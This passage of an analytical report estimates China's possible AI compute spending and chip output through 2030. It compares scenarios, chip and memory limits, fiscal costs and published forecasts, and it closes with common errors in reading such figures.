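The 2028 figure is only about a quarter of what firms would spend on current plans, so those plans must rely on imported chips, data centres abroad and Chinese chips with slower memory. Chinese firms were on course to rent the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s overseas by the end of 2027, up from 1 million this year, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The November US rule on overseas data centres could stop much of that growth.

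More money can't raise Chinese output quickly. A chip plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a plant started in early 2027 would open between 2030 and 2032. SMIC also takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished processors, compared with three at TSMC, according to a bank estimate reported by Tom's Hardware.

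Analysts disagree about whether China is short of processor wafers as well as memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, of which Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. The Goldman Sachs forecast implied a Chinese supply of about 9,000 a month in 2025. If Goldman's forecast is closer to the truth, a wafer shortage would limit chip production soon after the memory shortage eased, and the 2030 figures above are too high.

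Power would hardly be a constraint. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, projects that a data centre will need 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027, so 12.5 million would need about 7 gigawatts. Even if Huawei's chips used three times as much, the total would be 5% of the generating capacity that China added in 2024.

The slow path would cost 4.4 trillion yuan more than current plans between 2027 and 2030. If the central government borrowed all of it, the added debt would equal 2.6% of GDP in 2030, which it could easily afford. The fast path would cost 17.7 trillion yuan more, or 10.4% of 2030 GDP. In 2030 alone, the extra spending would equal about a quarter of all government revenue. State banks could lend much of the money, but Beijing would have to cut other programmes or force households and firms to spend less.

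Companies are in a weaker position than the state. *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who compares them to someone on a treadmill "that's speeding up and getting harder to run".

| Path | Extra money needed, 2027–30 | Limit reached first in 2028 | Limit reached first in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plans | – | Chips, unless imports and rentals continue | Company finances |
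| Slow path | 4.4 trillion yuan | Chips | Chips, unless memory output grows as fast as in Epoch's optimistic case |
| Fast path | 17.7 trillion yuan | Chips | Chips, with the budget also under severe strain |

A programme on the fast path would spend much of its money on memory and chip plants, so for several years it would resemble the Third Front more than a national supercomputer.

### Three scenarios for 2030

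The ranges below are shares of GDP in 2030, and the probabilities are rough judgements.

| Scenario | Share of GDP | Spending in 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current plans | 0.5–1.2% | $130–310 billion | 75% |
| Railway-scale priority | 1.2–2.5% | $310–640 billion | 20% |
| Wartime-scale mobilisation | 2.5–5% | $640 billion–$1.3 trillion | 5% |

**Current plans.** Companies lead and the state helps with land, power and credit. The bottom of the range is close to the official expectation of 800 billion yuan a year. At the top, spending keeps rising by about 0.1% of GDP each year after 2027. This scenario is the most likely because official statements since June have given companies the leading role, and because Beijing seems to want AI mainly for its practical uses. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for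 AGI. An official publication has also warned about data centres without enough demand, according to Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion*, which suggests some caution in the Party. Company spending of 1.1 trillion to 1.3 trillion yuan in 2027, with no large issue of government bonds for data centres, would suggest that this scenario is holding.

**Railway-scale priority.** The state orders its banks and telecom firms to build well beyond what customers pay for. Of the five single-technology programmes compared earlier, only the weapons programme averaged more than 1% of GDP, which suggests odds of about one in five. AI spending starts much closer to that level than the other programmes did, which raises the odds. But the chip shortage lowers them, since officials can see that money alone won't fill the data halls with chips. Wang notes that state investors already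 lead some of the largest funding rounds for AI companies, but those rounds are far too small to put China on this path.

Approval of the draft data-centre plan would be an early but weak sign. On the slow path, China would have to spend 2 trillion yuan more than currently planned in 2030 alone, which equals the draft plan's five-year total. A stronger sign would be more than 1 trillion yuan of bonds issued for computing in one year, or lending targets that favour data centres over housing and roads.

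**Wartime-scale mobilisation.** Only the Third Front and the Great Leap Forward, both carried out in a planned economy, reached this level, and neither focused on a single technology. The leadership would probably have to believe that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead, or that war was close. Spending would be the least visible sign of mobilisation. Beijing would more likely start by creating a central commission with power over every ministry, as it did for the atomic bomb, and by taking control of chips that private firms own. It might also order memory makers to stop supplying phone makers. The slow path would reach the low end of the range with another year and a half of growth, so a determined government could also get there gradually.

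With typical values of 0.85%, 2% and 4%, the probability-weighted average is 1.2% of GDP, or about $315 billion in 2030, which is higher than the most likely outcome. Mobilisation contributes 0.2 points of that average despite its 5% probability. Doubling its probability to 10%, and lowering that of current plans by the same amount, would raise the average to 1.4%.

### Changing one assumption at a time

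The base case is the slow path in 2030. It assumes Chinese factories produce 12.5 million H100-equivalents that year, the middle of the tenfold case. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

| Assumption changed | Spending in 2030 | Computing gained in 2030 (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base case) | $519 billion | 12.5 |
| Share of GDP stays at 0.85% | $216 billion | 10.3 |
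| Share of GDP reaches 4.8% | $1,222 billion | 12.5 |
| GDP grows by 2% a year | $471 billion | 12.5 |
| GDP grows by 6% a year | $571 billion | 12.5 |
| Exchange rate returns to 7.14 | $487 billion | 12.5 |
| Beijing decides two years later | $395 billion | 12.5 |
| Chip output only triples between 2028 and 2030 | $519 billion | 4.5 |
| Chip output matches Epoch's optimistic case | $519 billion | 22.5 |
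| Imports add 2.8 million H100-equivalents | $519 billion | 15.3 |
| 30% of the new capacity stands idle | $519 billion | 8.8 |

The share of GDP affects the spending estimate far more than anything else in the table. Growth and the exchange rate, which are often debated in discussions of China's economy, each change the estimate by 10% or less.

The growth of Chinese chip output affects computing power most. Varying it changes the result fivefold, while raising spending from 0.85% to 2% of GDP adds only a fifth more computing. Doubling spending again, to 4%, adds nothing because there are no more chips to buy. In practice, high prices would draw some extra supply from smugglers and from plants that make other chips, so the gain would be slightly above zero. Even so, CXMT's factories are a better guide to China's computing power in 2030 than the finance ministry's budget.

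A longer programme would change the result. By 2032 or 2033 the plants paid for with the extra money would be producing, so the share of GDP would start to matter for computing as well.

### What published forecasts imply

The best-known forecast of a Chinese national push is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, China realises in 2026 that it is falling behind and sends all its new AI chips to a "Centralized Development Zone". The zone ends up with 10% of the world's AI computing power, about as much as a single top American laboratory.

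The scenario gives no share of GDP, but Dean's supplement provides figures for estimating one. Dean projects that the world will spend $600 billion on AI data centres in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, and puts China's share of the world's computing at 12% to 13%.

| Year | World spending | China's part, at world prices | China's part, if computing costs 60% more | Implied share of China's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
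| 2026 | $600 billion | $72 billion (12%) | $115 billion | 0.3–0.5% |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $130 billion (13%) | $208 billion | 0.6–0.9% |

This treats China's share of the world's stock of chips as its share of new purchases, which is reasonable when the share stays roughly constant. The implied spending is no more than Chinese firms already plan. Rhodium's forecast of $193 billion for 2027 falls inside AI 2027's range for that year, and its $139 billion for this year is above the scenario's range for this year. The scenario's national effort therefore mostly changes who controls the chips. In Dean's projection, the share of China's computing that goes to AGI development rises to 90%, while China's share of the world's computing hardly changes.

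Beijing could therefore easily afford this scenario, but it would be politically hard because ByteDance and Alibaba would have to hand over the equipment that runs their businesses. The scenario also fits the chip limit. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant amounts of its own chips only in the early 2030s, or the late 2030s if America enforces its export controls strictly.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* looks further ahead but draws heavily on AI 2027's numbers, so it isn't independent support for them. It projects that China's share of world computing will rise from 11% in 2026 to about 15% by 2031. If world spending reached $2 trillion that year, about double the present level, China's share would cost $300 billion at world prices and $480 billion with the 60% premium. That is 1.1% to 1.8% of GDP, between current plans and a railway-scale priority.

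Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a future in which Chinese laboratories catch up without a large increase in state spending. They buy, smuggle and rent American chips, and train their models on the outputs of American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and is arguing for tighter controls, but its account of what limits them agrees with the calculation here. Changes in American policy could give China more computing by 2028 than spending another 1% of GDP could.

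### Common errors

The most damaging mistake is to read a five-year total as a yearly figure. The official expectation of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks, reported by Xinhua, would be 2.9% of GDP if it were all spent in one year, a larger share than railways took at their peak. This mistake is easy to make when reading the news. For example, *China plans $295B AI data center buildout* (Virata, 2026) opens with the draft plan's five-year total of 2 trillion yuan. Reading a ten-year total as a yearly figure exaggerates spending even more. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* reports that government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over ten years. In a single year, that would be 4.4% of GDP, nearly the share spent on the Third Front. The actual yearly rate was about a tenth of that, and AI was only one of the industries.

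**Counting company money twice** usually happens when a forecaster adds a government figure to a company figure from another source. Bank of America predicted up to $98 billion of Chinese AI investment in 2025, including $56 billion from the government and $24 billion from internet companies (Tech Wire Asia, 2025). Rhodium's company total for the same year was about $69 billion. Adding the bank's $56 billion gives $125 billion, but this may count the state telecom firms' purchases twice, because Rhodium's total includes them and the bank may have counted them as government money. Adding a railway-sized 2.1% of GDP to the 0.66% that firms already spend is the same mistake.

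**Treating a share of the budget as a share of GDP** inflates the estimate by a factor of six or more in today's China, where government revenue is 15.4% of GDP. A programme that takes 3% of revenue costs about 650 billion yuan a year, whereas 3% of GDP is 4.2 trillion. The mistake is easier to notice with the Third Front, because 39% of GDP would be implausibly high, but a small budget share can look plausible as a share of GDP.
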